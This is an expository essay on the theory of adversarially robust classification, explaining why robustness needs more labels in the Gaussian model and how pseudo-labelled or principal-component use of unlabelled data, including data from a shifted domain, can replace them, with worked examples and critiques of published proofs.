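# Shared sparsity and other shared structure: how unlabelled data from another domain can help a robust classifier

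## What is robust classification, and what could a second domain share with the first?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs fail when someone deliberately alters the input slightly. In a photograph, a change too small for a person to notice can produce a wrong label. Robust classification is the study of classifiers that keep the right label under every change to the input up to a fixed size.

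Training a robust classifier usually takes many more labelled examples than training one that is only accurate on ordinary inputs, and labels are expensive because people have to supply them. Unlabelled inputs are easier to collect, especially if they can come from another domain. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied how far such inputs can make up for missing labels. They point out that matching the lighting and backgrounds of an existing image collection is laborious, whereas a search engine gave them half a million loosely related images within hours. How much those images help depends on what the two domains have in common.

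### Two domains, and the direction between them

A domain here is a probability distribution over examples. The labelled domain supplies n labelled examples. People will use the classifier on this domain, so only its error there matters. The unlabelled domain is a different distribution that supplies N inputs without labels.

This set-up most resembles the branch of machine learning called domain adaptation, but it reverses the usual role of the second domain. In most domain adaptation, the labels come from one domain and the classifier has to work in another, as when a firm trains a spam filter on one company's mail and installs it at a second company. The method must therefore overcome the difference between the domains. In robust classification with out-of-domain data, the labels and the test data come from the same domain, and data from the second domain are an optional aid. If one finds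 that they don't help, one can discard them and be no worse off than before.

The simplest way to use the unlabelled inputs is to guess their labels. One trains a first classifier on the labelled examples, then uses its predictions on the unlabelled inputs, called pseudo-labels, as labels when training the final classifier. Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, and more will be wrong when the domains differ more.

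### Robust error

An adversary may move each coordinate of the input up or down by at most ε, the attack radius. For an image, a coordinate is the intensity of one colour in one pixel. Deng and colleagues use a radius of 8/255 in their main image experiment, which is eight steps on a scale of 255. The robust error of a classifier is the probability, over a random example, that at least one allowed change makes the classifier wrong. When ε = 0, this is the ordinary error. For any larger ε, it is at least as big, since the adversary may leave the input alone.

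Robust error depends on the classifier's predictions at neighbouring inputs, so it can't be minimised as ordinary error can, by picking the most probable label for each input separately. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three classes on a line, centred at −μ, 0 and μ. The middle class accounts for 30% of examples and the outer two for 35% each. The middle class is the most probable at 0, so the best ordinary classifier predicts it in an interval around 0. The more robust classifier never predicts it. If the interval is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every input in it past one edge or the other, so predicting the middle class there gains no robust accuracy and causes more errors on the outer classes.

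### The two-Gaussian model

Most of the theory uses a two-class model introduced in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input x comes from the normal distribution N(yμ, σ²I), so coordinate j equals yμⱼ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The two classes are round clouds of the same size, centred at μ and −μ. The unlabelled domain has the same form, with another vector, μ̃, in place of μ.

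The Gaussian model is a crude description of photographs, but it lets us write down the robust error exactly and see where each part comes from. For some of their theorems, Deng and colleagues broaden the model by passing the Gaussian input through a nonlinear map, much as an image generator turns random numbers into a picture, but they state their result on shared features only for plain Gaussians. Researchers still use the model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) derives the best robust linear rule for Gaussian classes whose noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

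### What an attack costs a linear classifier

A linear classifier has a vector of weights w. It multiplies each coordinate of the input x by its weight, adds the results to get the score w·x, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If y is the true label, the prediction is correct when y(w·x), called the margin, is positive.

Without an attack the margin is a normal random variable with mean μ·w and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of squared weights). Now let the adversary in. Raising coordinate j by ε changes the score by εwⱼ, and lowering it changes the score by −εwⱼ. Whichever direction hurts, the adversary takes it, and the margin falls by ε|wⱼ|. The adversary can do this in all coordinates at once, so the total loss is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. *The Interplay between Distribution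 Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the same loss in one line. The classifier errs when the reduced margin is zero or less, which gives

robust error = Q((μ·w − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂)),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

Noise in separate coordinates is independent and partly cancels, so it enters this formula as the square root of a sum of squares. The adversary's changes all push in the same direction, so they add up in full. If w has length 1 and is spread evenly over k coordinates, the effect of the noise is the same for every k, but the effect of the attack is ε√k, which is 10ε for 100 coordinates and 100ε for 10,000.

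All this depends on the adversary having a separate limit for each coordinate. If the limit applied to the overall length of the change instead, the loss would be ε‖w‖₂, which depends on the length of the weight vector but not its direction. Dobriban and colleagues prove that in this case, when the classes are equally frequent, the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one.

### The best robust classifier

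Rescaling w doesn't change the robust error, so we can fix its length at 1. The error is then smallest when w maximises μ·w − ε‖w‖₁, which is the sum over coordinates of μⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ|. Each weight should have the same sign as its μⱼ, since otherwise both terms are negative. Coordinate j then contributes (|μⱼ| − ε)|wⱼ|. If |μⱼ| is below ε, any nonzero weight lowers the sum, so the best weight is zero. Over the remaining coordinates, the sum is largest when the size of each weight is proportional to |μⱼ| − ε.

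The best robust weights come from moving every entry of μ towards zero by ε and setting entries smaller than ε in absolute value to zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. Deng and colleagues call it "hard-thresholding", which normally means keeping the surviving entries at full size, but their formula is soft-thresholding. The smallest possible robust error is Q(‖T(μ)‖₂/σ), where T(μ) is the shrunken vector.

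With μ = (3, 1.2, 0.5) and ε = 1, the shrunken vector is (2, 0.2, 0). The third coordinate carries information about the class, but the adversary can erase it because ε is larger than 0.5. For σ = 1, the formula gives the following errors.

| Weights | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.2, 0.5), best without attack | 0.05% | 3.3% |
| (2, 0.2, 0), best under attack | 0.10% | 2.2% |
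| (1, 0, 0), first coordinate only | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The robust choice doubles a very small ordinary error and cuts the robust error by a third. Nearly all of that reduction comes from relying on the first coordinate.

The two aims conflict because the entries of μ differ in size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) notes that when the entries are all equal and larger than ε, shrinking them doesn't change the vector's direction, so the same weights are best for both aims.

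In this model, no classifier with a curved boundary can do better than the best linear rule. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) restate a theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues to that effect in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. An adversary could ignore the particular input and shift every example of class +1 by the same amount, moving the mean from (3, 1.2, 0.5) to (2, 0.2, 0), and shift every example of class −1 by the opposite amount. The result is an ordinary classification problem with closer means, and the best classifier for it is linear with weights (2, 0.2, 0). An adversary who chooses the best shift for each input does at least as much damage, so no classifier's error against that adversary can be lower than the linear rule's error on the shifted problem. The linear rule has exactly this error against the strongest adversary, so it is optimal.

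### Why useless coordinates are expensive

Two classification problems can be equally easy without an attack but differ greatly in difficulty under one. Dan and colleagues compare two mean vectors of length 6, with σ = 1. The first has the value 6/√d in all d coordinates, and the second has a single entry of 6 and zeros elsewhere. The best ordinary error is about one in a billion for both. If ε = 6/√d, which is 0.06 when d = 10,000, the adversary can cancel every coordinate of the first vector, and no classifier does better than random guessing. The same attack only shrinks the nonzero entry of the second vector from 6 to 5.94, and the robust error stays between one and two in a billion.

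That comparison concerns the best classifier for a known μ. In practice, a learner has to estimate μ from examples, and the estimate will be slightly off in every coordinate, including those where μ is zero. Suppose d = 10,000, μ equals 1 in 100 coordinates and 0 in the other 9,900, σ = 3 and ε = 0.5. Weights of 1 on the useful coordinates and 0 elsewhere give an ordinary error of 0.043% and a robust error of 4.8%. Adding a weight of 0.01, with either sign, on each useless coordinate raises the ordinary error only to 0.045%, but raises the robust error to 49%. Each stray weight is negligible, but their absolute values sum to 99, almost as much as the useful weights, and the adversary can exploit all of them at once.

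Averaging 90,000 labelled examples would still leave errors of roughly that size. A sensible remedy is to shrink the estimated mean by ε, as Dobriban and colleagues do for finite samples, which removes every stray weight smaller than 0.5. This works when labels are plentiful, but with 100 labelled examples the error in each estimated entry has a standard deviation of 0.3, and about one useless coordinate in ten would survive. Knowing which coordinates are useful would let us remove all the others, however many labels we had.

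### What the second domain could supply

That list is the support, the set of coordinates in which the two class means differ. In the two-Gaussian model, these are the coordinates where μⱼ is not zero. The size of the support, s, is the sparsity, and a problem is sparse when s is small compared with d. The best robust classifier may use fewer coordinates than the support contains, because the support depends only on μ, but the cut-off also depends on ε. For μ = (3, 1.2, 0.5), the support has three coordinates and the robust weights use two of them.

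(Both words have other uses nearby. The "data sparsity" of Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, is a scarcity of samples in large regions of the input space, which is a different matter, and their "support" is the region where the data lie.)

Two domains have a shared support when the class means differ in the same coordinates in both, though the sizes and signs of the differences may vary freely. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with pets. The eyes, ears and body shape help to tell one kind of cat from another. The same features help to tell one kind of dog from another, though ears may matter a great deal for dogs and little for cats. Unlabelled dog pictures could then show which features to look at when classifying cats.

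Suppose the cats have μ = (3, 1.2, 0.5) and the dogs have μ̃ = (−2, 1, 3), each followed by the same long run of zeros. With σ = 1, a classifier with weights μ would give about 84% of the dogs the opposite sign from the one in the model, so its pseudo-labels would be a poor guide to the cats' weights. Yet the two vectors have the same support. Swapping which kind of dog counts as +1 reverses every sign in μ̃ but does not change the support. A method that looks only for the support can therefore use a domain whose classes have no counterpart in the labelled one. Deng and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such a method lowers the number of labels that suffice from order √d to order √s, up to logarithmic factors.

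The pet example fits the mathematics only loosely, because a photograph's coordinates are its pixels, not ears and eyes, and an ear can appear at almost any pixel. The assumption makes sense for images only if an earlier step turns each picture into a list of features in which "ear shape" has a fixed place. The limit on the adversary's changes must also carry over to that list.

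## Why does robustness need more labels, and can unlabelled data replace them?

In the earlier example, tiny errors in 9,900 useless weights did almost no harm until an adversary exploited all of them at once. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* proves that, because of this effect, robustness can require many more labels. In the two-Gaussian model, at a suitable noise level, a single labelled example gives an ordinary error of 1%, yet every learning method has a robust error near one half until it has seen roughly √d examples. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a robust error of one half without using any data.

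### One label or √d labels

The theorem concerns a mean vector μ of length about √d, with entries of typical size 1, and noise σ of order d^(1/4). For d = 10,000, let every entry of μ be 1 and let σ = 6. A single coordinate then gives very little information about the class, because the noise is six times as large as the mean, but all 10,000 coordinates together separate the classes almost perfectly.

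The simplest learner multiplies each labelled input by its label, which gives both classes the mean μ, and averages the results to get its weights. These weights equal μ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in every coordinate. Without an attack, the margin has a mean of about d. Its standard deviation is σ times the length of the weight vector, or about σ√d·√(1 + σ²/n). For n = 1, the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is close to √d/σ². This ratio doesn't shrink as d grows if σ is of order d^(1/4), so one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

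Under attack, the margin also loses ε times the sum of the absolute weights. While σ/√n is well above 1, noise dominates each weight, and the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n. The sum is then about 0.8dσ/√n. For the margin to stay positive on average, ε times this sum must be less than d, so n must exceed about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² is of order √d, the learner needs order ε²√d labelled examples. For ε = 0.5, the exact formula gives these errors:

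| Labelled examples | Noise in each weight | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 3 | below 0.001% | 92% |
| 9 | 2 | below 0.001% | 22% |
| 16 | 1.5 | below 0.001% | 0.6% |

Someone who knew μ exactly could reach a robust error below one in a trillion, so the only difficulty is estimating μ. The gap also widens with d. When d = 100 million and σ = 60, one example still gives an ordinary error of 0.3%, but it takes about 690 examples to bring the robust error below one half, compared with 7 when d = 10,000.

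Robustness to very small attacks needs no extra labels. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, a single example gives a robust error of at most 1% for any attack radius ε up to d^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.025 when d = 10,000. For larger radii, up to 1/4, the corresponding guarantee needs 64ε²√d examples.

### Why no other learner does better

The lower bound in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* shows that averaging is not a poor method. If μ is drawn at random from N(0, I), the best estimate of it after n examples is the average described above, multiplied by n/(σ² + n) to allow for the noise. The entries of this estimate have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is 0.16 for one example and σ = 6.

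If every entry of the guess is smaller than ε, the adversary can subtract the whole guess from each input of class +1 and add it to each input of class −1. As far as the learner can tell from its examples, inputs of class +1 scatter around the guess and inputs of class −1 scatter just as widely around its negative. After the shift, both classes scatter around zero in the same way, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner uses its examples, so it covers neural networks as well as linear rules. The adversary needs to know only the training data, not the classifier.

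Without an attack, the same guess works well. Its entries are tiny, but there are d of them, so their combined length is comparable to the noise along any one direction.

To cancel the guess completely, the adversary must be able to cancel its largest entry, which exceeds the typical one by a factor of order √(log d). The expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d), where the log d comes from this factor. This bound on n grows with d at nearly the same rate as the number of examples the averaging method needs, but its constant is much smaller. For 100 million coordinates, σ = 60 and ε = 0.5, the bound rules out success with up to 6 examples, while averaging needs several hundred.

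### How general is the gap?

Deng and colleagues extend both halves of the result to their wider model, where x = ρ(yz) for a Gaussian seed z with mean μ and a nonlinear map ρ. The classifier computes d features of x with another fixed map and applies a linear rule to them. It also needs an offset b, because a nonlinear map can move the midpoint between the classes away from zero. They use half of the labels to estimate the weights and half to estimate the offset, so "n = 1" in their first theorem means two labelled examples. For large d, those two examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. Their second theorem shows that the robust error stays near one half until n reaches order ε²√d/log d.

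The proof of the second theorem reduces an attack on the pixels to an attack on the seed. Suppose that changing each seed coordinate by at most δ changes each pixel by at most Lδ. Then an adversary who can change each pixel by up to ε can reproduce the effect of changing each seed coordinate by up to ε/L, so the earlier argument applies to the seed.

This shows that the gap remains under a good deal of distortion, but the conditions are stricter than they look. If each pixel is the sum of k seed coordinates with weights 1/√k, then L = √k, and the number of examples the theorem proves insufficient falls by a factor of k. The theorem also draws μ from N(0, I), so the distance between the seed's two class means is about twice the square root of the number of seed coordinates. A map with a bounded stretching factor can't turn this into the required distance of order √d unless the seed has order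 d coordinates. Deng and colleagues cite image generators as instances of their model, but many of these turn a few hundred random numbers into many thousands of pixels, so the lower bound doesn't cover them when the classifier works directly on pixels.

For other kinds of data, the gap can vanish. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* also covers inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each agreeing with a class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, and one example is again enough. In experiments on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, rounding likewise greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robust training. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10,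 which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacked images classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack it classified about 87% of new images correctly, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The setting is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, where a method must succeed for every distribution of the data. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension V of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family has no robust error,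 order V/η examples are enough to reach a robust error of η, apart from a term for the required confidence. This holds whatever changes the adversary may make, and ordinary learning needs the same order. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) independently proves the same bound.

The two results compare ordinary and robust learning on different sets of distributions. For linear classifiers V is about d, so even an ordinary learner needs order d examples on some distributions, and robustness doesn't raise that worst case. The Gaussian model is a much easier family, on which ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs order √d, both far below d. With only √d examples, the general bound on the robust error is of order d/√d, which is greater than 1, so it gives no information. Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast their result with the extra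 examples that robustness requires in the Gaussian model.

The general theorem also relies on an unusual learner because, as Montasser explains, for some families with V = 1, no method that outputs a single member of the family can learn robustly. Both 2026 proofs therefore train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and let them vote. An adversary may be able to fool each classifier separately, but to beat the vote, one altered input has to fool at least half of them. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part includes each example with probability one half. They show that if you leave out each of m examples in turn and test the vote on it, at most 60V of the m tests fail. This approach can require a lot of computation, since Montasser proves that for some families the number of training runs must grow exponentially with V, however many examples there are.

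### Replacing labels with pseudo-labels

In the Gaussian model, a classifier needs few labels to reach good ordinary accuracy, and it can then label further inputs itself. In 2019, three groups used this to replace the extra labels that robustness needs with unlabelled inputs from the same domain as the labelled ones.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, analyse pseudo-labelling with two classifiers, both built by averaging. The first averages the labelled examples and assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled inputs. The final one averages only those pseudo-labelled inputs. In the example with d = 10,000 and σ = 6, a first classifier built from one labelled example assigns the wrong pseudo-label 0.3% of the time. Sixteen unlabelled inputs are then nearly as useful as sixteen labelled ones, and the robust error for ε = 0.5 falls from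 almost 100% to about 0.6%.

Even poor pseudo-labels are useful. An input with the right pseudo-label contributes μ to the average, and one with the wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ. If a fraction p is wrong, the signal in the average is (1 − 2p)μ, which is shorter than μ but points the same way. Only the direction affects a linear classifier's predictions, so wrong pseudo-labels only mean that the noise must shrink further, which takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many inputs. That factor is 1.04 when 1% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and 9 when a third are.

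A little of the first classifier's noise returns through the pseudo-labels. The amount is small because a pseudo-label records only which side of a boundary an input fell on, so it depends on the input's noise along just one direction out of 10,000. In the example, the returning noise adds about 9 to the sum of absolute weights, while μ itself contributes 10,000.

Carmon and colleagues allow for harder problems by letting n₀ be the number of labels that ordinary learning needs, with σ² = √(d·n₀). Their theorem then reads as follows, provided that ε is below one half and ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough:

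- n₀ labels give an average ordinary error of at most one third;
- 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) labels give an average robust error of at most 0.1%;
- n₀ labels and 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled inputs also give an average robust error of at most 0.1%.

The total amount of data grows by a constant factor, but nearly all of it can be unlabelled. Much of the difference between 4 and 288 comes from a conservative bound on the effect of the pseudo-labels. The proof guarantees only that the signal keeps one sixth of its length, and a signal that weak requires 36 times as many inputs.

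*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for the same procedure. With σ at most d^(1/4)/32, one label and order ε²√d unlabelled inputs give a robust error of at most 1%. Uesato and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on Gaussian data. A classifier fails under attack either because it is already wrong on the unaltered input or because some allowed change alters its prediction. The robust error is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the probability that a change alters the prediction. The second part is often larger, and one can check it without labels. One network they cite classified 87% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack and 46% with one. Of its 54 points of robust error, 13 were ordinary mistakes and 41 came from unstable predictions.

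This suggests a second way to train, in which the network learns to give an altered input the same prediction it currently gives the unaltered one. The method still needs labels to keep the predictions accurate, because a classifier can be perfectly stable by always predicting the same class.

### Finding the direction without labels

For the Gaussian model, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use the first principal component of the unlabelled inputs instead of pseudo-labels. This is the direction in which the inputs vary most. Noise contributes a variance of σ² in every direction, and the distance between the two classes adds ‖μ‖² = d along μ. In the running example, the variance is 10,036 along μ and 36 in any perpendicular direction, so the unlabelled inputs can be used to find the line through the two class means.

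Unlabelled inputs can't show which end of the line belongs to which class, since swapping the labels leaves the inputs unchanged. One labelled example is enough to tell. In the running example, the class means lie more than 16 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the chance that the labelled example falls on the wrong side is negligible.

Zhai and colleagues prove that order d unlabelled inputs are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. This is many more than the √d in the pseudo-label results. Standard calculations for principal components suggest that order √d would probably be enough here too, because the variance along μ is so much larger than in other directions. The table uses n₀ = 1 for Carmon and colleagues to make the results comparable, though the permitted noise differs somewhat between rows.

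| Method | Labels | Unlabelled inputs | Robust error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging labelled examples | 64ε²√d | none | 1% |
| Pseudo-labels, Carmon and colleagues | 1 | 288ε²√d | 0.1% |
| Pseudo-labels, Uesato and colleagues | 1 | order ε²√d | 1% |
| Principal component, Zhai and colleagues | 1 | order d | 1% |

Zhai and colleagues also prove a bound for general classifiers, which adds the instability of the predictions to a standard bound on the ordinary error. This bound uses the exact instability over the whole domain, so we can't use it to work out how many unlabelled inputs we need to estimate the instability.

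### Labels and inputs in image experiments

Researchers can test whether unlabelled images can replace labelled ones by hiding known labels. Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels from CIFAR-10 and treated 32,000 other training images as unlabelled. Robust accuracy was 32.5% with the labelled images alone, 54.1% with the unlabelled images added, and 55.5% with all the labels available. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they kept 1,000 labels and used 60,000 unlabelled images. The corresponding accuracies were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. They measured these accuracies with an attack that they found weaker than others, so the figures are somewhat too high, but they used the same attack for all three figures in each set.

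Carmon and colleagues ran a similar comparison with many more labels. They started with the 73,000 labelled training images of SVHN and added the dataset's 531,000 extra images without their labels. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, depending on the type of attack and training. Using the true labels of the extra images in place of the pseudo-labels added at most one more point.

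## How different may the unlabelled domain be before pseudo-labels fail?

When the unlabelled inputs come from the labelled domain, the first classifier mislabels them only as often as it errs on ordinary inputs, and the average of the pseudo-labelled inputs points along μ. When they come from another domain, the first classifier may mislabel many more of them, and even perfect pseudo-labels would lead the final classifier towards μ̃ instead of μ. Deng and colleagues prove that pseudo-labels still work if the class means of the two domains are close enough. They also state that pseudo-labels can be worthless if the means are too far apart, but their printed proof has a gap.

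### The procedure

Their method adds an offset to the two-step averaging described earlier:

1. Compute the weights ŵ from the first half of the labelled examples, as before. Average the inputs in the second half, ignoring their labels, to get b̂, an estimate of the midpoint between the classes.
2. Give an unlabelled input x̃ the pseudo-label +1 if ŵ·(x̃ − b̂) is positive, and −1 otherwise.
3. Average the unlabelled inputs with pseudo-label +1, and separately those with pseudo-label −1. Half the difference between the two averages is the final weight vector, and half their sum is the final offset.
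4. Use the final weights and offset to classify new inputs from the labelled domain.

The separate averages in step 3 matter when the unlabelled domain contains more of one class, because they cancel the midpoint m between the classes. Suppose 70% of the domain's inputs belong to class +1. Even with perfect pseudo-labels, multiplying every input by its pseudo-label and averaging all the results together would give μ̃ + 0.4m, which can point well away from μ̃.

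Step 1 has no such protection. If the second half contains only one example, b̂ lies near one of the class means, and about half of that class falls on the wrong side of the boundary. The theorem that two labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of 1% does not account for this case. A moderate constant number of labels is enough, because the two classes are then seldom very unequal in size.

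Deng and colleagues leave the labelled examples out of step 3 to simplify the analysis, so those examples affect the final classifier only through the pseudo-labels. In their image experiments, they train on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples together.

### A guarantee for nearby domains

Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the class means of the labelled domain, and μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ those of the unlabelled domain. The relative mean shift is the larger of ‖μ̃₁ − μ₁‖ and ‖μ̃₂ − μ₂‖, divided by ‖μ̃₁ − μ̃₂‖. Without labels, we can match the two domains' classes either way round, so we take the smaller of the two resulting values. In the two-Gaussian model the shift is ‖μ̃ − μ‖/(2‖μ̃‖).

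The third theorem of Deng and colleagues guarantees a robust error of at most 1% from a constant number of labels, which depends on neither d nor ε, and order ε²√d·log d unlabelled inputs. Apart from the logarithm, this is the number of unlabelled inputs that sufficed when both sets came from one domain. The conditions are:

- The relative mean shift is below some constant c₀, which is itself at most 1/4.
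- Both classes make up more than a fixed fraction of the unlabelled domain.
- The noise in both domains has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and its size is at most of order d^(1/4).
- The class means are order √d apart in both domains, and in the unlabelled domain the constant in front of √d is sufficiently large.
- Knowing the value of one weighted sum of an unlabelled input's coordinates doesn't move the expected values of the coordinates too far.
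- The dimension d is sufficiently large.

There has to be an upper limit on ε, although the theorem doesn't include one, because the attack can reduce the classifier's margin by up to ε√d, and that margin is only a constant times √d.

The proof first shows that the unlabelled class means lie well inside the correct sides of the first classifier's boundary, so at least 90% of the pseudo-labels are right. As in the same-domain case, wrong pseudo-labels only shorten the signal, and there must be enough unlabelled inputs to make the noise small compared with it. The signal now points along μ̃.

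The part of the noise that is correlated with the pseudo-labels doesn't average out. With Gaussian noise, this part has length at most about 0.8σ, which is negligible beside a signal of order √d. But the theorem also allows other kinds of noise, for which this part can be of order √d, so the appendix requires the unlabelled classes to be sufficiently far apart.

Finally, the proof applies the new classifier to the labelled domain. If D is the distance between the unlabelled class means, each mean lies D/2 from their midpoint. The matching labelled mean can be closer to the boundary by at most D times the relative mean shift. A shift of 1/4 therefore removes at most half of this margin, and a shift of 1/2 could remove all of it.

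### Estimating the shift from other distances

Deng and colleagues relate the shift to several standard measures of how much two distributions differ. One is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most τ for each pair of matching classes, the matching means are at most τ apart, so the relative mean shift is at most τ/(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ − 2τ), provided that the denominator is positive. The shift is therefore at most 1/4 if τ is at most one sixth of the distance between the labelled means.

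A small Wasserstein distance is reassuring, but a large one is little evidence that pseudo-labels will fail, especially in high dimensions. Let d = 10,000, let μ equal 1 in every coordinate, and let σ = 6, as before. The labelled means are 200 apart, so τ may be at most 33. If the noise doubles in the unlabelled domain and the means stay where they are, the relative mean shift is zero, but the Wasserstein distance between matching classes is 600. Measuring the distance class by class also requires labels in the second domain.

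Another measure, the H-divergence, is the largest difference in how often any one classifier from a chosen family predicts +1 on the two distributions. For linear classifiers, the bound that Deng and colleagues derive doesn't go to zero when the divergence does. If the family includes every linear boundary, zero divergence means the two distributions are identical, because the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a distribution. The nonzero remainder is then a weakness of the bound, and Deng and colleagues are mistaken to attribute it to the limited capacity of linear classifiers and to say that two distributions can differ a good deal at zero divergence.

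### When shifted data work better

A difference between the domains can even help. The best robust weights are proportional to μ with every entry moved towards zero by ε, while averaging same-domain inputs gives weights proportional to μ. If the unlabelled domain has the shrunken vector as its mean, averaging its inputs gives the best robust weights. Deng and colleagues use this idea in their fourth theorem. They assume that every entry of μ is at least ε, set μ̃ to μ minus ε in every coordinate, and conclude that the shifted inputs lead to a robust error no higher than same-domain inputs do.

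However, the example in the proof doesn't show a gain. It gives μ̃ a squared length of dε², which corresponds to μ = 2ε and μ̃ = ε in every coordinate. These vectors are parallel, so the two classifiers coincide with unlimited data. With limited data the shifted inputs are worse, because their signal is half as strong against the same noise, so it takes four times as many of them to reach the same accuracy. For d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, sixteen correctly labelled inputs from the labelled domain give a robust error of 0.6%, and sixteen from the shifted domain give 92%.

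A strict gain needs entries of different sizes. Take μ = (3, 1.2, 0.5), again with ε = σ = 1. Unlabelled inputs from the same domain lead to weights in the direction of μ, which have a robust error of about 3.3%. If the unlabelled domain instead has mean (2, 0.2, 0), weights in the direction of that mean have a robust error of 2.22%, the lowest possible. With unlimited unlabelled inputs from this domain, the pseudo-label procedure reaches 2.25%. The small gap arises because a first classifier with weights μ mislabels about 3% of the shifted inputs, and noise that enters through the pseudo-labels pulls the final weights slightly back towards μ. (One entry of μ is below ε here, which the theorem doesn't allow, but the mechanism is the same.) In simulations by Deng and colleagues, the shifted data also gave the lower robust error at every ε they tried.

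I'm wary of reading much into this gain. Anyone who knows ε can get the same benefit from same-domain inputs by shrinking the averaged weights directly, and there is no reason to expect a second domain's means to be shrunk by the right amount. The example is more useful as a warning about the relative mean shift. The shift is 0.37 here and exactly 1/2 in the example with parallel means, and the data help in both cases even though both values are outside the range that the third theorem covers.

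### Inputs that carry no signal

A search engine will also return pictures that have nothing to do with the task. Carmon and colleagues model this by drawing only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs from the two classes. The rest are noise centred at zero, and the first classifier gives each of them an effectively random pseudo-label.

Adding the noise inputs shrinks the signal in the average from μ to αμ. As with wrong pseudo-labels, N has to grow to compensate, here by a factor of 1/α². Carmon and colleagues prove that n₀ labels and 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀)/α² unlabelled inputs are enough for an average robust error of at most 0.1%, where n₀ is again the number of labels that ordinary learning needs. They also prove that the factor 1/α² is unavoidable for this method. When μ is 1 in every coordinate, replacing 288 with a small enough constant leaves the robust error near one half.

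If a quarter of the inputs are relevant, the method needs 16 times as many inputs in total, and four times as many relevant ones, than if all of them were relevant. A task that needed 16 inputs when all were relevant would now need 256, of which 64 are relevant. With perfect filtering, 64 inputs would be enough, since 16 of them would be relevant. Filtering is therefore worthwhile, but the method works without it. The theorem also requires α, the fraction of inputs that are relevant, to be large compared with (n₀/d)^(1/4), which is 0.1 when d = 10,000 and n₀ = 1.

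These inputs do little harm because they have no structure of their own. Carmon and colleagues note that similar conclusions hold if the irrelevant inputs cluster around some other point, as long as the direction of that point is nearly perpendicular to μ. But this requires the first classifier to split the cluster roughly in half, and it can fail to do so when the unlabelled domain has two widely separated clusters.

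### When the second domain misleads

Deng and colleagues prove in their fifth theorem that, with high probability, pseudo-labelling the worst unlabelled domain with a relative mean shift of at least 1/2 gives a robust error of at least 49%. This bound need not hold for every domain with such a shift. For example, if μ̃ = μ/10, the shift is 4.5, but the averaged inputs still point along μ.

The proof uses labelled classes centred at ±μ and unlabelled classes centred at ±v, with v perpendicular to μ. It assumes many more labels than coordinates, so the first classifier points almost exactly along μ. This classifier does not separate the two unlabelled clusters, so each pseudo-label is just the sign of the input's noise along μ. In the final average, v cancels but the noise along μ remains, because its sign always matches the pseudo-label. The final weights therefore point along μ, which is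 the best ordinary direction for the labelled domain.

The proof gets the 49% error from inputs centred at v, which belong to the unlabelled domain. A classifier that points along μ is useless there, but the theorem is about the labelled domain, so the proof as printed doesn't establish it.

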